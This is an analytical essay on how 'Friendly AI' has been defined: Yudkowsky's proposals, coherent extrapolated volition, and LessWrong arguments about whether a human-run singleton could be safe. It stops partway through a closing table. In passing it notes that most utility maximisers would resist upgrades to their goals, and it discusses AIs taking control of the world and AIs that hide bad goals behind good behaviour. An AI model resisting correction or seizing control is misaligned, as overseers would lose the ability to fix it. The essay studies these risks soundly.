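# Is "Friendly AI" well defined, and would a human-like world ruler be safe?

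## Where the idea of Friendly AI came from, and the argument about human rulers

Friendly AI is an early name for a machine that is more intelligent than humans, benefits humanity, and continues to do so as it grows and changes itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, coined the term. The capital F marks a technical sense that doesn't require the AI to be warm or good company, though writers still disagree about exactly what it does require. Some of them have also applied the standard to people. They argue that human values change when people gain power, and might change further if people could edit their own minds. If so, humans are not Friendly either, and a single world power controlled by humans would be a catastrophe for much the same reason as a badly designed machine.

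### The worry behind the term

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit, in 2000, at first to make AI arrive sooner. He then began to worry about what kind of AI would arrive, and in June 2001 the institute published his near-book-length answer, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* used the term "Friendly AI" for systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and called for "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" from them and from all more advanced systems.

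Yudkowsky worried that an AI could destroy people without hating them, simply because its goal left them out. He thought the resentful robot of the films owed more to human social instincts than to anything likely in a machine. In a case he attributed to sceptics, somebody asks an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and the AI turns the whole solar system into computing hardware for the job, exterminating humanity along the way. Yudkowsky found the case less hopeless than it sounds, because everyone who hears it knows at once that the machine has behaved badly. He reasoned that people already have the knowledge needed to make this judgement, and that an AI that fully understood that knowledge could make the judgement too.

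Yudkowsky also wanted an AI's good behaviour to last beyond its first day, so he wanted designers to be cautious in the way a bridge engineer is. A cautious forecaster of a toll bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. In the same way, AI designers should assume that an AI will change itself quickly and without human help, that no balance of power will restrain it, and that nobody will get a second try after a fatal mistake. Friendliness would then have to survive drastic changes in the AI's intelligence, its picture of the world and even its philosophy. Designers could not rely on any safeguard that works only while the AI is unintelligent or misinformed. They should also test the idea against the hardest case, because an AI that stays Friendly when it commands advanced nanotechnology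 will probably stay Friendly in charge of traffic lights, but the reverse does not hold.

Most researchers now say "alignment" instead of "Friendly AI", and by it they mean making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, and by 2017 the title of its technical agenda referred to "aligning" machine intelligence with human interests. Alignment is a broader term, since it applies to a chatbot that flatters its users as well as to a machine that could run the world. In one common use of the word, an AI can also be aligned with its owner and still do great harm to everybody else, but such an AI would not be Friendly.

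### Five terms

The discussion relies on a small vocabulary, most of which has homely equivalents.

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, and an agent with that function prefers outcomes with higher numbers. Yudkowsky explained what a goal is with the example of a thermostat that turns on the air conditioning at 74 degrees and the heating at 72, and so steers the room towards 73. A utility function for the thermostat would give 73 degrees the highest number and temperatures further away lower numbers. The thermostat doesn't predict or compare outcomes, but a mind, as he described it, predicts where each available action would lead and compares the results. In his example, taking an action has a desirability of 23.75 and not taking it has a desirability of 8.94, so the mind takes it.

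An agent self-modifies when it changes its own goals, reasoning or machinery, or builds a successor. A smoker who takes a drug to dull her craving does this in a small way, because she is weakening a desire she would rather not have. An AI that can read and rewrite its own program could change every part of itself.

Recursive self-improvement is self-modification in which each improvement makes the agent better at finding the next. A machinist does something similar by using a lathe to make parts for a more precise lathe, then using that one to make a still better one. Yudkowsky expected the process to run fast in an AI, partly because transistors switch much faster than neurons fire and partly because an AI can add hardware. The economist Hanson disagreed, and their debate in late 2008 helped spread the word "foom" for a very rapid version of the process.

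A superintelligence is a mind that far outperforms the best human minds at practically everything. A pocket calculator already outperforms people this much at long division, and a superintelligence would have the same advantage in science, strategy and persuasion.

The last term, singleton, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and means a world order with one decision-making power at the top that can prevent threats to its own position. A stable national government comes close inside its borders, where it has the final say and no private army can unseat it, but unlike a singleton, it has neighbours. The definition does not specify who or what holds the power, so a world government, a dictator or a machine could each qualify.

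### From machines to people

Human failings were part of the case for Friendly AI from the beginning. Some of Yudkowsky's contemporaries held that no truly Friendly AI would ever take near-absolute power, even temporarily. Yudkowsky replied that they were confusing having physical power with using it as a human dictator would. He called such use "definitely unFriendly", but he thought having the power was harmless in itself, since a being could have unlimited power and never use it in a way that anybody minded.

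Yudkowsky argued that people mistrust power itself because evolution has given humans a tendency to abuse it. Among humans, he thought, the only practical way to be free is to make sure that nobody can interfere with you, so much of human ethics warns against acquiring too much power. That warning might not be needed for an AI without the tendency. He then described a "Sysop Scenario", in which a superintelligence acts as a kind of operating system for all the matter in human space. It would make it impossible to kill, harm or alter people without their permission, and would otherwise leave them alone. This superintelligence would effectively be a singleton. Yudkowsky was willing to consider giving a machine that position, for reasons that would count against giving it to a person.

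Yet the same document also takes human beings as its model. Near the end, Yudkowsky requires the AI to handle any philosophical crisis "as well and as altruistically as a human". Oddly, this makes people both the source of the standard and a leading example of failure to meet it. The two roles are consistent, because a person may judge well about right and wrong and still be unable to hold great power safely.

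That oddity became apparent in 2010 on LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky had founded. A user called Mass_Driver posted *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?*, an essay about what to do if self-improving AI runs into limits. Humanity might destroy itself first, computer hardware might stop improving, or software efficiency might have a ceiling. Mass_Driver thought that even a stunted AI could be dangerous, and illustrated this with figures described in the essay as wrong by many orders of magnitude. Suppose that supercomputers manage 10^20 operations per second, and that it would take 10^36 to carry out coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. An AI that stalled at 10^25 could not work out what humanity would want, but it might still be able to seize the world's cars, satellites and factories.

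Mass_Driver therefore suggested a "shield AI" as a stopgap. It would value keeping the world roughly as it is and would never control more than a fixed amount of each of several thousand kinds of resource. It would mainly find and destroy AIs that grew too powerful too quickly.

Phil Goetz, another user, wrote that he could not accept the plan "since I hope to be one of those AIs." He added that the morals of Friendly AI fit poorly with those of transhumanism, the movement to use technology to take people beyond their present limits, and that people who knew both sets of ideas seemed to think about only one at a time.

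Mass_Driver asked whether Goetz would wait a decade or so, given all the medicine he needed to stay healthy, and how anyone could tell a person who wanted to become an AI for the sake of it from one who wanted to rule the world. Goetz retorted that the would-be rulers would be the ones warning everyone that other people's AIs were dangerous. Mass_Driver answered that the designers of a shield AI could publish its code in advance and show that it contained nobody's memories, personality or secret agenda, which assumes that a powerful machine should not have a human personality.

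A user called wedrifid was harsher, saying that a Friendly AI, or anybody else, should stop Goetz by any means necessary if he were growing too powerful too quickly. Wedrifid's reason was that a recursively self-improving Goetz would be as unfriendly as any machine. Goetz asked how wedrifid could infer that, and said he would be insulted if anyone preferred the average of all human utility functions to his own.

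Wedrifid answered that Goetz had no well-specified set of goals that would stay fixed while he rewrote everything else about himself. This would be a problem even if Goetz's values were good. "Humans don't even keep the same values when you give them power", wedrifid wrote, let alone when they are hacking their own brains. The claim that power changes people's values is at least familiar, and wedrifid inferred that the effect of self-modification would be worse, but gave no evidence for either.

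The other users who replied to *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?* disagreed about what made a powerful Goetz dangerous. One called any AI that seeks resources for its own goals at everyone else's expense unfriendly by definition. This is an objection to selfishness, so it would apply even if Goetz's values never changed. Another user asked this one to stop using "friendly" in its everyday sense on a site where it had a technical one. Somebody else would probably have felt safer with Goetz as world dictator than with a direct democracy that polled the whole world on every question. One user defended minds like the one Goetz hoped to become, arguing that a mind copied from a scanned brain would find it much harder than a purpose-built AI to prove that a change to itself was an improvement, so it would change far more slowly and be less of a threat. This may be right about speed, but a mind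 that cannot prove a change is an improvement will also struggle to prove that the change leaves its values alone, which was wedrifid's worry.

### The argument in four premises

Wedrifid was talking about one man. The argument about human rulers extends his point to governments and then to the whole world. Its conclusion is about a "human-like singleton", meaning a singleton that is ruled by people, organised like a human government, or run by a mind copied from a human.

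1. A mind is Friendly only if its goals are good and those goals survive its own changes.

2. Human values do not survive the gain of power, and they would survive self-modification less well.

3. Institutions do no better at keeping their values than people do.

4. A singleton has nothing outside it that could correct it.

Conclusion: a human-like singleton would be a catastrophe.

Under premise 1, a ruler who means well on taking office has met only half of the standard. Premise 2 counters the reply that we could choose an exceptionally good person, and premise 3 counters the reply that we could rely on a constitution and a civil service instead of on anyone's character. Premise 4 makes a ruler's failure more serious. When the rulers of an ordinary state go wrong, other states can resist them, shelter their victims or outlast them, but nobody can do this when one power rules the world.

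The premises need different kinds of support. Premise 1 states part of what "Friendly" means, so no observation could refute it, although someone might propose a better definition.

Premise 2 makes two empirical claims. Historians and psychologists can study what power does to people, but the claim about self-modification is a prediction, because nobody has yet watched a human mind rewrite itself. For both claims, the argument needs the change to be value drift, meaning change that the earlier self would not have approved on reflection. People also change their minds for good reasons, and we cannot distinguish the two kinds of change by observation alone.

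Premise 3 is also empirical, but it depends on a conceptual question. Checking whether a ministry or parliament keeps its values requires first deciding what it means for the institution, as distinct from its members, to have values.

Premise 4 is mostly conceptual, because by definition no outside power can overrule a singleton. The definition doesn't cover correction from within. A world government might have courts, elections and quarrelling factions, and how well these would work without outside pressure is an empirical question.

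The conclusion also contains a value judgement that is missing from the premises. Together, the premises describe a world power whose values will change and which no outsider can stop. Concluding that this would be a catastrophe requires a further assumption, either that the values would probably change for the worse or that losing the original ones would be terrible in itself.

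## What "Friendly" has been taken to mean

In the LessWrong argument about Goetz, wedrifid asked for fixed goals and another user asked for unselfish ones, so they were using the same name for different tests. Published definitions of Friendly AI differ similarly. Some describe what a machine does, and others describe its goals, how the future turns out, or how much danger there is. A person could pass one of these tests and fail another, so we can't say whether humans are Friendly without knowing which test is being used.

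### Five definitions

In 2012 Chris Hallquist, a LessWrong writer, collected several definitions in *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"*, and his readers added more. (To taboo a word, on LessWrong, is to stop using it and say what you mean instead.)

The oldest definition, Yudkowsky's from 2001, describes a Friendly AI as one whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. He deliberately left its internal design open, so it would not need a copy of the human friendship instincts as long as it did what a human would roughly call friendly. He expected twenty futurists to give twenty answers about what counts as friendly, but he thought he could resolve some of the disagreement. Part of it arises because people picture the AI doing different jobs, such as running a city's traffic or running a whole solar system. Another part is about facts, which he illustrated with a planet where two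 parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight in the legislature over which side of the road to drive on. Both ultimately want fewer accidents, so a perfectly Friendly traffic controller would send the cars down whichever side actually has fewer. For the remaining disagreement, he offered a summary that included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", which he said was for his fellow humans and not for a young AI.

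A fuller answer comes late in the same work, under the heading "The Actual Definition of Friendliness". Yudkowsky divides a person into three layers: the mental machinery that practically all healthy humans share, the abilities and strengths of feeling that vary along a bell curve, and the personality, which includes the person's beliefs. He wants the AI's moral judgement to rest on the shared machinery and the bell curves, and not on its programmer's personality. To find what humanity as a whole prefers, he treats each person's preference as a cloud of outcomes that satisfy it more or less well, and overlays everyone's clouds. Selfish preferences spread out thinly because each centres on a different person, while altruistic ones pile up in the same place. Yudkowsky compares the difference to that between incoherent light and a laser. He calls the result "programmer-independent normative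 altruism".

He did not mean that the AI should always choose the midpoint between competing demands. If a boy wants a whole candy bar and a girl wants to share it equally, the fair division is half each, not three-quarters for the boy. Likewise, if 95% of humanity agreed on what is basically fair and the remaining 5% each wanted the entire solar system, their demands would not change the answer.

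This longer definition covers where an AI's goals come from as well as how it behaves, but it doesn't require the AI to keep its original goals. Yudkowsky explains why with the example of an AI that sets out to type "friendly" and finds a stray "q" after the "r". Unless the AI has some reason to think "frqendly" is better, it deletes the "q", because the letter did not come from its plan. He treats a programmer's mistake about the AI's goals, or about its whole design, as the same sort of accident. If the programmers realise they got something deeply wrong, the AI should be able to agree with them and rewrite itself as they should have written it. So the AI has to keep trying to do what its makers were rightly trying to do, but its particular goals may change.

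Seven years later, in the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) used the term for both a body of technique and its product, "an AI created with specified motivations". This defines Friendly AI by its inner goals, but doesn't require those goals to last, or even to be good. Yudkowsky obviously wanted good ones, since in the same passage he wrote of knowing how to build a "nice AI", but his definition also covers a machine built to torment people.

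In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), Yudkowsky stated the problem in terms of outcomes: designers must ensure that a "generally intelligent, self-improving, eventually superintelligent system realizes a positive outcome". A system could change its goals many times and still meet this description if the outcome was good, so goal preservation is only a possible means. Yudkowsky recommended that the AI learn human values in detail and inherit them as a basis for further reflection, but someone could reject that advice and still accept his statement of the problem.

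The definition by risk comes from *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), a paper about "oracle" AIs, which only answer questions. It describes Friendly AI as "AI systems designed to be of low risk". This doesn't require an AI's goals to last, or the AI to benefit anyone. Read literally, it doesn't even require the AI to be safe, since an AI designed to be low-risk may turn out not to be.

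The definition closest to wedrifid's is in Muehlhauser and Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion* (2012): "an AI with a stable, desirable utility function". It concerns inner goals and is the only one of the five that explicitly states goal preservation. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* narrows down the sort of utility function such writers had in mind to one that attaches value to states of affairs in the world. An agent that worked for a reward signal instead might take control of the signal, a failure known as wireheading.

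Muehlhauser wanted a "stable" Friendly AI to be able to change its mind about important things. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) described the task as encoding "human (or at least humane) values" in a utility function, but warned against encoding all of today's values. If the ancient Greeks had built superintelligent machines and given them Greek values as their final goal, we would think the result a tragedy, because we tend to count the prohibition of slavery as progress. Presumably we are far from perfect too. One solution they mention is to give the machine a procedure for working out what our values would be if we knew more and were wiser. The procedure would stay stable, while the values it produced could improve.

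### Hallquist's complaint and the replies

Hallquist was puzzled by Muehlhauser's remark that "Friendly AI may be incoherent and impossible". The Singularity Institute's website defined a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humanity. Hallquist wrote that surely Muehlhauser didn't mean this idea was incoherent.

He then showed that two papers used "friendly" in ways that didn't match their own definitions. Armstrong and his co-authors argued that if we could design a friendly oracle, we could most likely design a friendly AI that isn't restricted to answering questions, so the restriction would be unnecessary. This doesn't follow if "friendly" means low-risk, because the restriction might be what keeps the risk low. It makes sense only if "friendly" means having a safe utility function, since an AI that stays in its box because it wants to would probably be safe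 without the box.

Muehlhauser and Salamon's discussion seemed to imply that neither an oracle nor a "nanny AI" is a kind of Friendly AI. (A nanny AI, proposed by AI researcher Ben Goertzel, is a mildly superhuman guardian that protects humanity from dangers, including more powerful AIs.) But either could have a stable, desirable utility function. Hallquist guessed that "Friendly" had a much narrower meaning by this point in the paper, covering only AIs whose utility function is an ideal extrapolation of human values or close to one.

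Other sources from the period use the term just as loosely. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* page lists the oracle as a regularly proposed solution to the problem of Friendly AI, whereas Muehlhauser and Salamon had apparently treated it as an alternative to Friendly AI. In January 2013, the opening of Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* contained three different ideas: a positive effect on humanity, the reliable implementation of human values, and a desire not to harm humans. Goertzel, as one of Hallquist's readers pointed out, wrote in 2002 as if Friendly AI were one particular approach to giving machines morality, and in 2006 as if it covered powerful AIs that are beneficent in general.

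Almost everyone wants AI to be beneficial, but far fewer people have reason to think that an AI must have a utility function that captures idealised human values. Hallquist was concerned that if "Friendly" covers both, readers who accept the aim may unknowingly accept the design too, without having seen an argument that it is the best or only way to achieve the aim.

One of the oracle paper's authors replied that they had always meant an AI based on a utility function, and had listed it under that heading. He had written of low risk because he thought the challenge was to get a superintelligence that humanity survives, and that "all the nice stuff is easy to add on after that". His reply confirms that their stated definition was broader than the one they were using.

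Muehlhauser answered that a nanny AI may be "FAI-complete", meaning that building one might require solving every problem of building a full Friendly AI. He concluded that a nanny AI would be a Friendly AI, even if it didn't sound like one. Someone, apparently Hallquist, replied that this does not follow, because anyone who can build a jet engine could probably build a bicycle, but a jet engine isn't a bicycle.

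Muehlhauser had a better answer on incoherence. In his scenario, a beneficial superintelligence requires something like coherent extrapolated volition, but nobody ever manages to make sense of combining and extrapolating human values. He suspected that "Can we extrapolate the coherent convergence of human values?" might be a badly formed question, with a better one nearby that nobody has found yet. This is a real possibility, but it would show that the method was incoherent and the aim therefore out of reach, not that the aim itself made no sense. The aim would make no sense only if we were confused about what "beneficial to humanity" means, and in the reply to Muehlhauser, he was asked whether he meant that.

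A more cynical reader suggested that the term was deliberately vague, to make people agree that Friendly AI was a good thing before they knew what it was. Somebody replied with a comparison to quicksort, a well-known method of putting a list in order. To know exactly what "quicksort" means is to know how to quicksort, they argued, so anyone who knew in sufficient detail what "Friendly AI" meant would already have its source code. On that view, some vagueness is inevitable until the work is finished. Another reader asked how, in that case, Yudkowsky could meaningfully say that he wanted to find out how to build a Friendly AI.

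The best answer was that "Friendly AI" names a job, like sorting a list quickly without using much extra memory, rather than a method of doing it, like quicksort. We can describe a job before we have anything that does it, and even when nothing can. The halting problem is to write a program that can tell, for any other program, whether it will ever stop. The required inputs and outputs are clear, but no such program can exist. So Friendly AI could be well defined and still be impossible. This answer supports naming a goal in advance, but it doesn't show that anyone has described Friendly AI as precisely as the halting problem, and "beneficial" is far less precise than that.

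Hallquist gave his own diagnosis in a follow-up, *I think I've found the source of what's been bugging me about "Friendly AI"*. A reader had sent him to Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which sorts genies into three kinds: those you can safely tell to do what you should wish for, those for which no wish is safe, and those that are not very powerful or intelligent. If that is right, any powerful machine that doesn't bring doom will be able to bring utopia, so it hardly matters which of these two properties "Friendly" refers to.

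Hallquist thought there might be a middle ground. He wrote that none of us is qualified to design a utopia, but we can recognise some changes as improvements and others as disasters. An AI might one day understand human values only about that well. He proposed separate names, "utopia AI" and "safe AI". One reader added another category, "Obedient AI", which would have to be much less powerful than a Friendly AI because it must act slowly enough for a human to check that it is obeying.

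Hallquist's charge seems to apply more to the papers than to Yudkowsky, who had at least stated the claim that connects the broad sense to the narrow one. The papers switched between the two senses without stating it. But the claim needs defending, and anyone who favours a modest, cautious AI will deny it.

### Five hard cases

Strictly speaking, a rock and a person fail every definition because neither is an AI. The table omits that condition but otherwise follows the definitions' literal wording.

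| Case | Beneficial behaviour (2001) | Specified motivations (2008) | Positive outcome (2011) | Low risk (2012) | Stable, desirable utility function (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rock | Outside the definition, since it makes no plans | No, it has no motivations | Outside the definition, since it will never be superintelligent | Yes, though nobody designed it | No, on any useful sense of "utility function" |
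| An AI that only answers questions | Depends on what its answers lead people to do | Yes, if its designers gave it that motive | Depends on what people do with it, and on other AIs | Yes, if the restriction holds | Possibly |
| A nanny AI | Depends on whether its restrictions count as harm | Yes, if it does the job for the reasons its designers chose | Unclear, since it may only postpone the outcome | Perhaps, compared with having no guardian | Possibly, though Muehlhauser and Salamon seemed to deny it |
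| A kind person | Yes in ordinary life, unknown with vast power | No, nobody specified her motives | Depends on how much power she gets | Yes in ordinary life | Probably not |
| A machine that keeps a slightly wrong goal for ever | Depends on whether the error hurts anyone | Yes, if the error was in the specification | Depends on how much the error matters | Depends on its power and on the error | Stable, but desirable only if "good enough" will do |

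The rock shows that safety is easy to achieve if we ask for nothing else. It counts as Friendly only under the risk definition, because that definition doesn't require any benefit. Several of the answers for the oracle and the nanny AI are conditional, which is reasonable because the effects of these designs depend so much on how people use them.

A machine with a slightly wrong goal is the most awkward case for anyone who thinks of Friendliness as goal preservation, because its perfect stability makes the error permanent. A reader of Hallquist's post asked whether a "good enough" utility function would count as desirable, and whether it would have to let people upgrade the machine to be good enough. Most agents that maximise a utility function would try to stop the upgrade, since a successor with different goals would interfere with their current ones, so designers would have to build in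 the permission explicitly. Yudkowsky's 2001 design, in which the AI treats its makers' mistakes like typos, was an attempt to avoid this problem.

A reader in the same discussion mentioned a short story by Yudkowsky in which an AI remakes human life but leaves out one value. The reader first recalled Yudkowsky saying that nobody should run such an AI, but corrected this after someone looked up his comments. Yudkowsky apparently thought the change in the story was a net improvement, but objected to the process that produced the AI because it would usually leave the world worse off. On this account, he judged the AI by its outcome and the project that built it by its risk. A ruler could likewise be judged by how the reign went or by how it was likely to go.

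### Which definitions could a human fail?

The behaviour and outcome definitions are clear about extreme cases but vague about those in between. Yudkowsky thought that was sufficient for a start. He required a definition to settle at least as many cases as human intuition does, and guessed that at least 95% of people would agree that it is unFriendly to exterminate humanity to solve the Riemann hypothesis. He also required that whatever the definition left unsettled should matter far less to any individual than the benefits everybody shares. There is still plenty of room to disagree about whether a nanny AI that bans dangerous research is Friendly.

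"Low risk" is vague until somebody specifies the harm and the acceptable probability, but then it is probably the easiest of the five to apply. "Specified motivations" is clear enough but too broad. In Muehlhauser and Salamon's definition, "desirable" is as vague as "beneficial". "Stable" is clearer, though we can't tell from either word whether anyone could build a powerful mind that stays stable while rewriting itself.

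The newer word, alignment, is also ambiguous. It covers both goals and behaviour, although a machine with bad goals may behave well for as long as that is useful to it. It also leaves open whether the match with people's intentions has to survive self-modification, so an AI could be aligned at first and later rewrite itself out of alignment.

People fail the test of specified motivations for the trivial reason that nobody specified theirs. Saints and tyrants both fail it, so failing it is no reason to fear either.

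They probably fail the test of a stable utility function too, but it isn't obvious that they have a utility function at all. Hallquist's readers argued about this at length. One maintained that adding a kind of wrapper can turn a model of any agent, including a human, into a model that maximises utility. Another objected that the wrapper merely assigns 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. He called this the Texas sharpshooter's fallacy, after the man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. Such a number can't have guided the choice, because you can work it out only once you know the action. If we allow the wrapper, even a rock has a very stable utility function. If we don't, a human may fail the test just because her preferences are circular, like those of a machine another reader imagined, which always prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. She might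 be indecisive or easy to exploit, but we wouldn't yet know that she was dangerous.

The tests of behaviour, outcome and risk are different, because a human who fails one of them has done harm or is likely to. Whether a human passes depends on evidence about particular people with particular amounts of power. Someone with a blameless private life could still fail, because the 2001 definition also applies to whatever the agent becomes.

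The argument about human rulers can therefore go wrong in the way Hallquist described. It is easy to show that people lack stable, well-specified goals, and so are not Friendly in the narrow sense. It is much harder to show that they would be disastrous with great power, and so are not Friendly in the broad sense, but the conclusion about a human-like singleton depends on this second claim. Wedrifid's reply to Goetz moved from the first claim to the second in a couple of sentences. Justifying that step would require evidence that minds without fixed goals tend to do terrible things when they become powerful.

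In 2001 Yudkowsky required that a Friendly AI be less likely to fail than an upload (a human mind run as software) that had improved itself to superintelligence. He wrote that the upload might go wrong through "inherent turpitude or a messed-up self-enhancement". He gave no number for either risk when he stated the requirement, but he allowed that a small difference between them would matter less than the danger of a war fought with nanotechnology or biological weapons in the meantime.

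## Whether human values give an AI a definite target

Most definitions of Friendly AI rely on human values somewhere, usually in a word like "beneficial" or "desirable". *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, published in The New Atlantis, illustrates the difficulty with a robot babysitter. A child asks for a bowl of ice cream. The robot knows the risks of fat and sugar, but it also knows that children need some fat, and that this child is terribly sad and the ice cream might cheer her up. With better forecasts, the robot could learn exactly what the ice cream would do, but not how much the child's mood matters compared with her health. People have always argued about such trade-offs, and the article accuses Friendly AI theorists of ignoring the argument.

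*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed giving an AI a procedure, also called CEV, for finding out what people want. Yudkowsky did not want to write the answers down himself. He pointed out that human psychology contains hundreds of drives, so an AI that followed ten commandments would ignore everything the ten left out. For example, it might keep everyone safe but take away their liberty.

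### How CEV would work

Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, meaning what he would choose if he knew the relevant fact. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this idea to everybody and to much harder questions. The AI would work from models of people's minds, so it would have more information than their behaviour alone provides.

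Under Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would extrapolate the wishes of every living human and give the programmers' wishes no extra weight. Yudkowsky arrived at this rule by asking what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and were sincerely afraid of getting it wrong. He could not expect them to leave out Muslims, and they could not expect him to include only Muslims, but each side could ask the other to include everyone.

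The AI then works out what each person would want after four improvements. The first is knowing more, as Fred does once he learns where the diamond is. The second is thinking faster, by which Yudkowsky also means thinking better. For example, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might prefer a simpler method after another week's thought.

The third improvement makes her more the person she wishes she were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect others. In fact he hates Steve, but he also thinks hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so the AI leaves the murder out of his volition. The last improvement is that people have "grown up farther together", which means the AI models how they would influence one another instead of imagining each person deciding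 alone.

Yudkowsky uses three rough measures to decide what counts as agreement. Spread is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when he would refuse the banana if he got it and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. People's wishes cohere when many of them strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and nobody strongly disagrees. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a mild, muddled one held by 60%, so this isn't a majority vote.

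The AI needs more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it, because ruling out one narrow possibility leaves nearly all the others open, while steering humanity into one closes nearly all the others. Predictions about our wiser selves also become harder to check the further those selves are from us. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our remote future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for no reason we can understand. This would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, since protecting them would do little harm if the prediction were wrong.

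Before he finished the document, he stopped insisting that the starting procedure include this rule, though he still liked the asymmetry as a feature of a world he might live in. CEV was only a starting point, and its first task was to work out what people would want in its place. He came to fear that rules requiring so much agreement would make it too hard to replace a poor starting point with a better one.

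### Would people's wishes agree?

LessWrong user Phil Goetz argued in 2012 that people's values are too opposed to give an AI a definite target. He claimed that most people alive think women should not have full rights and homosexuals should be killed or at least persecuted. He gave no figures, though a large minority would be enough for his argument. He wrote that opponents of gay marriage value its absence directly rather than miscalculating its long-term effects, so more knowledge would not change their minds. Some other values conflict by their nature. Two people cannot both be the alpha male, for example, though they can both enjoy physical luxury.

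His readers replied that many such values do depend on beliefs about facts. A man who opposes gay marriage because God forbids it might stop if he learned that there was no God. Better information would probably reduce disagreement but not remove it, because a psychopath may remain one even when well informed. Where people still disagree, CEV should leave the matter alone, but that does little for a minority that needs protection.

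Yudkowsky conceded that CEV might do something worse than nothing. Suppose 80% of people remained selfish even after extrapolation. They might agree on a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create innocent conscious beings and torture them, because the rule would not hurt the 80%. He called this "a real possibility" but refused to forbid it in advance, because he thought programmers who write their own moral conclusions into the AI are taking over the world. As one safeguard, he considered a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could approve it or switch the AI off, but could not edit it.

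Goetz also thought that values in a human brain are like numbers spread across a network of neurons with no top or bottom, so none of them is final, or pursued for its own sake. A goal-directed program, by contrast, typically separates final values from instrumental values, which it pursues as means. If Goetz was right, nobody could extract a person's final values and give them to a machine.

One reader answered that every goal-directed agent has means and ends, whatever it is made of. A better answer is that CEV doesn't need a list of final values. We can ask what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was, regardless of how his brain stores his wishes. Yudkowsky agreed that "Human psychology doesn't run on utility functions". Goetz's picture is a bigger problem for the third improvement, because Fred hates Steve and also wishes he didn't, and in a network with no top, neither attitude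 automatically outranks the other.

In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued that a prediction about humanity is a range of possible futures with a probability for each, and that there may be no single collective volition that applies to all of them. He found convergence especially hard to imagine because the laws of physics are still unsettled. He also objected that the theory assumes history will reach a final state.

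The charge about a final state seems unfair, because Yudkowsky wanted CEV to give humanity "a breathing space to grow up" and did not expect people to use it forever. The argument from physics is also weak, since no likely discovery about particles would make most people want to be exterminated. But the general worry is reasonable, and Yudkowsky had allowed for it. The AI could report that humanity doesn't want anything in the relevant sense. It might first vary how far it extrapolated and try one alternative order of evaluation, but it should stop if people's wishes still didn't cohere.

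The AI also wouldn't have to predict individuals exactly. It might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would accept some proposition, and Yudkowsky thought this could be enough for "emergency first aid". These precautions make a false answer less likely, but they can't help the AI find the right answer if there isn't one. Hibbard added that if CEV failed and shut itself down, nothing would stop another group from building a superintelligence by some other method.

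Extrapolation might also converge on something arbitrary. A reader of Yudkowsky's later essays on ethics suggested that the arguments a person comes to trust may depend on which she hears first, and even on her mood at the time. For example, someone who hears about the suffering of farm animals before the poverty of farmers might reach a different view of farming than if she had heard about them in the opposite order, and she might be equally confident either way.

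CEV could treat this as another source of spread by trying many orders and acting only on the conclusions they share. Yudkowsky accepted that different starting procedures might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard, and he didn't mind as long as we ended up in a "Nice Place to Live". But people at each endpoint would presumably judge their own place nice, so that test doesn't help much in choosing between them.

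The philosopher Joe Carlsmith found the same difficulty in a view he was inclined to accept, that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), he listed circularity and indeterminacy among the view's problems and concluded that it cannot provide a privileged and authoritative standard without strong empirical assumptions. Defenders of CEV can reply that a person should start with the changes to herself that look good on almost any path of reflection. Humanity may also be so far from what it wants that everyone could gain from the first steps, even if people would later disagree about where to go.

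### The smoker who says she wants to quit

All this assumes that the AI can tell what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't reveal this. They were studying inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's goals from their actions.

They describe a person with three mathematical objects. Her policy, π, specifies what she does in every possible situation. Her reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much she wants it. Her planner, p, turns the reward function into a policy, so p(R) = π, and it contains all her skill, bias and weakness of will. The machine is given all of π and has to find p and R, which is like finding two numbers from only their product.

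A smoker may tell everyone that she wants to quit, yet throw away her cigarettes every Sunday night and buy another packet every Monday morning. All six accounts in the table predict this behavior.

| What she wants | How she pursues it | Why she buys cigarettes on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| To quit | Sensibly, except when she has a craving | The craving wins |
| To smoke, and to have people's approval for trying to stop | Perfectly | She gets both |
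| To do whatever she does at each moment | Perfectly | Buying is what she wants at that moment |
| Nothing | By a fixed routine that ignores her wants | Buying comes next in the routine |
| The opposite of whatever she does | As badly as possible | Buying is the worst thing she could do |
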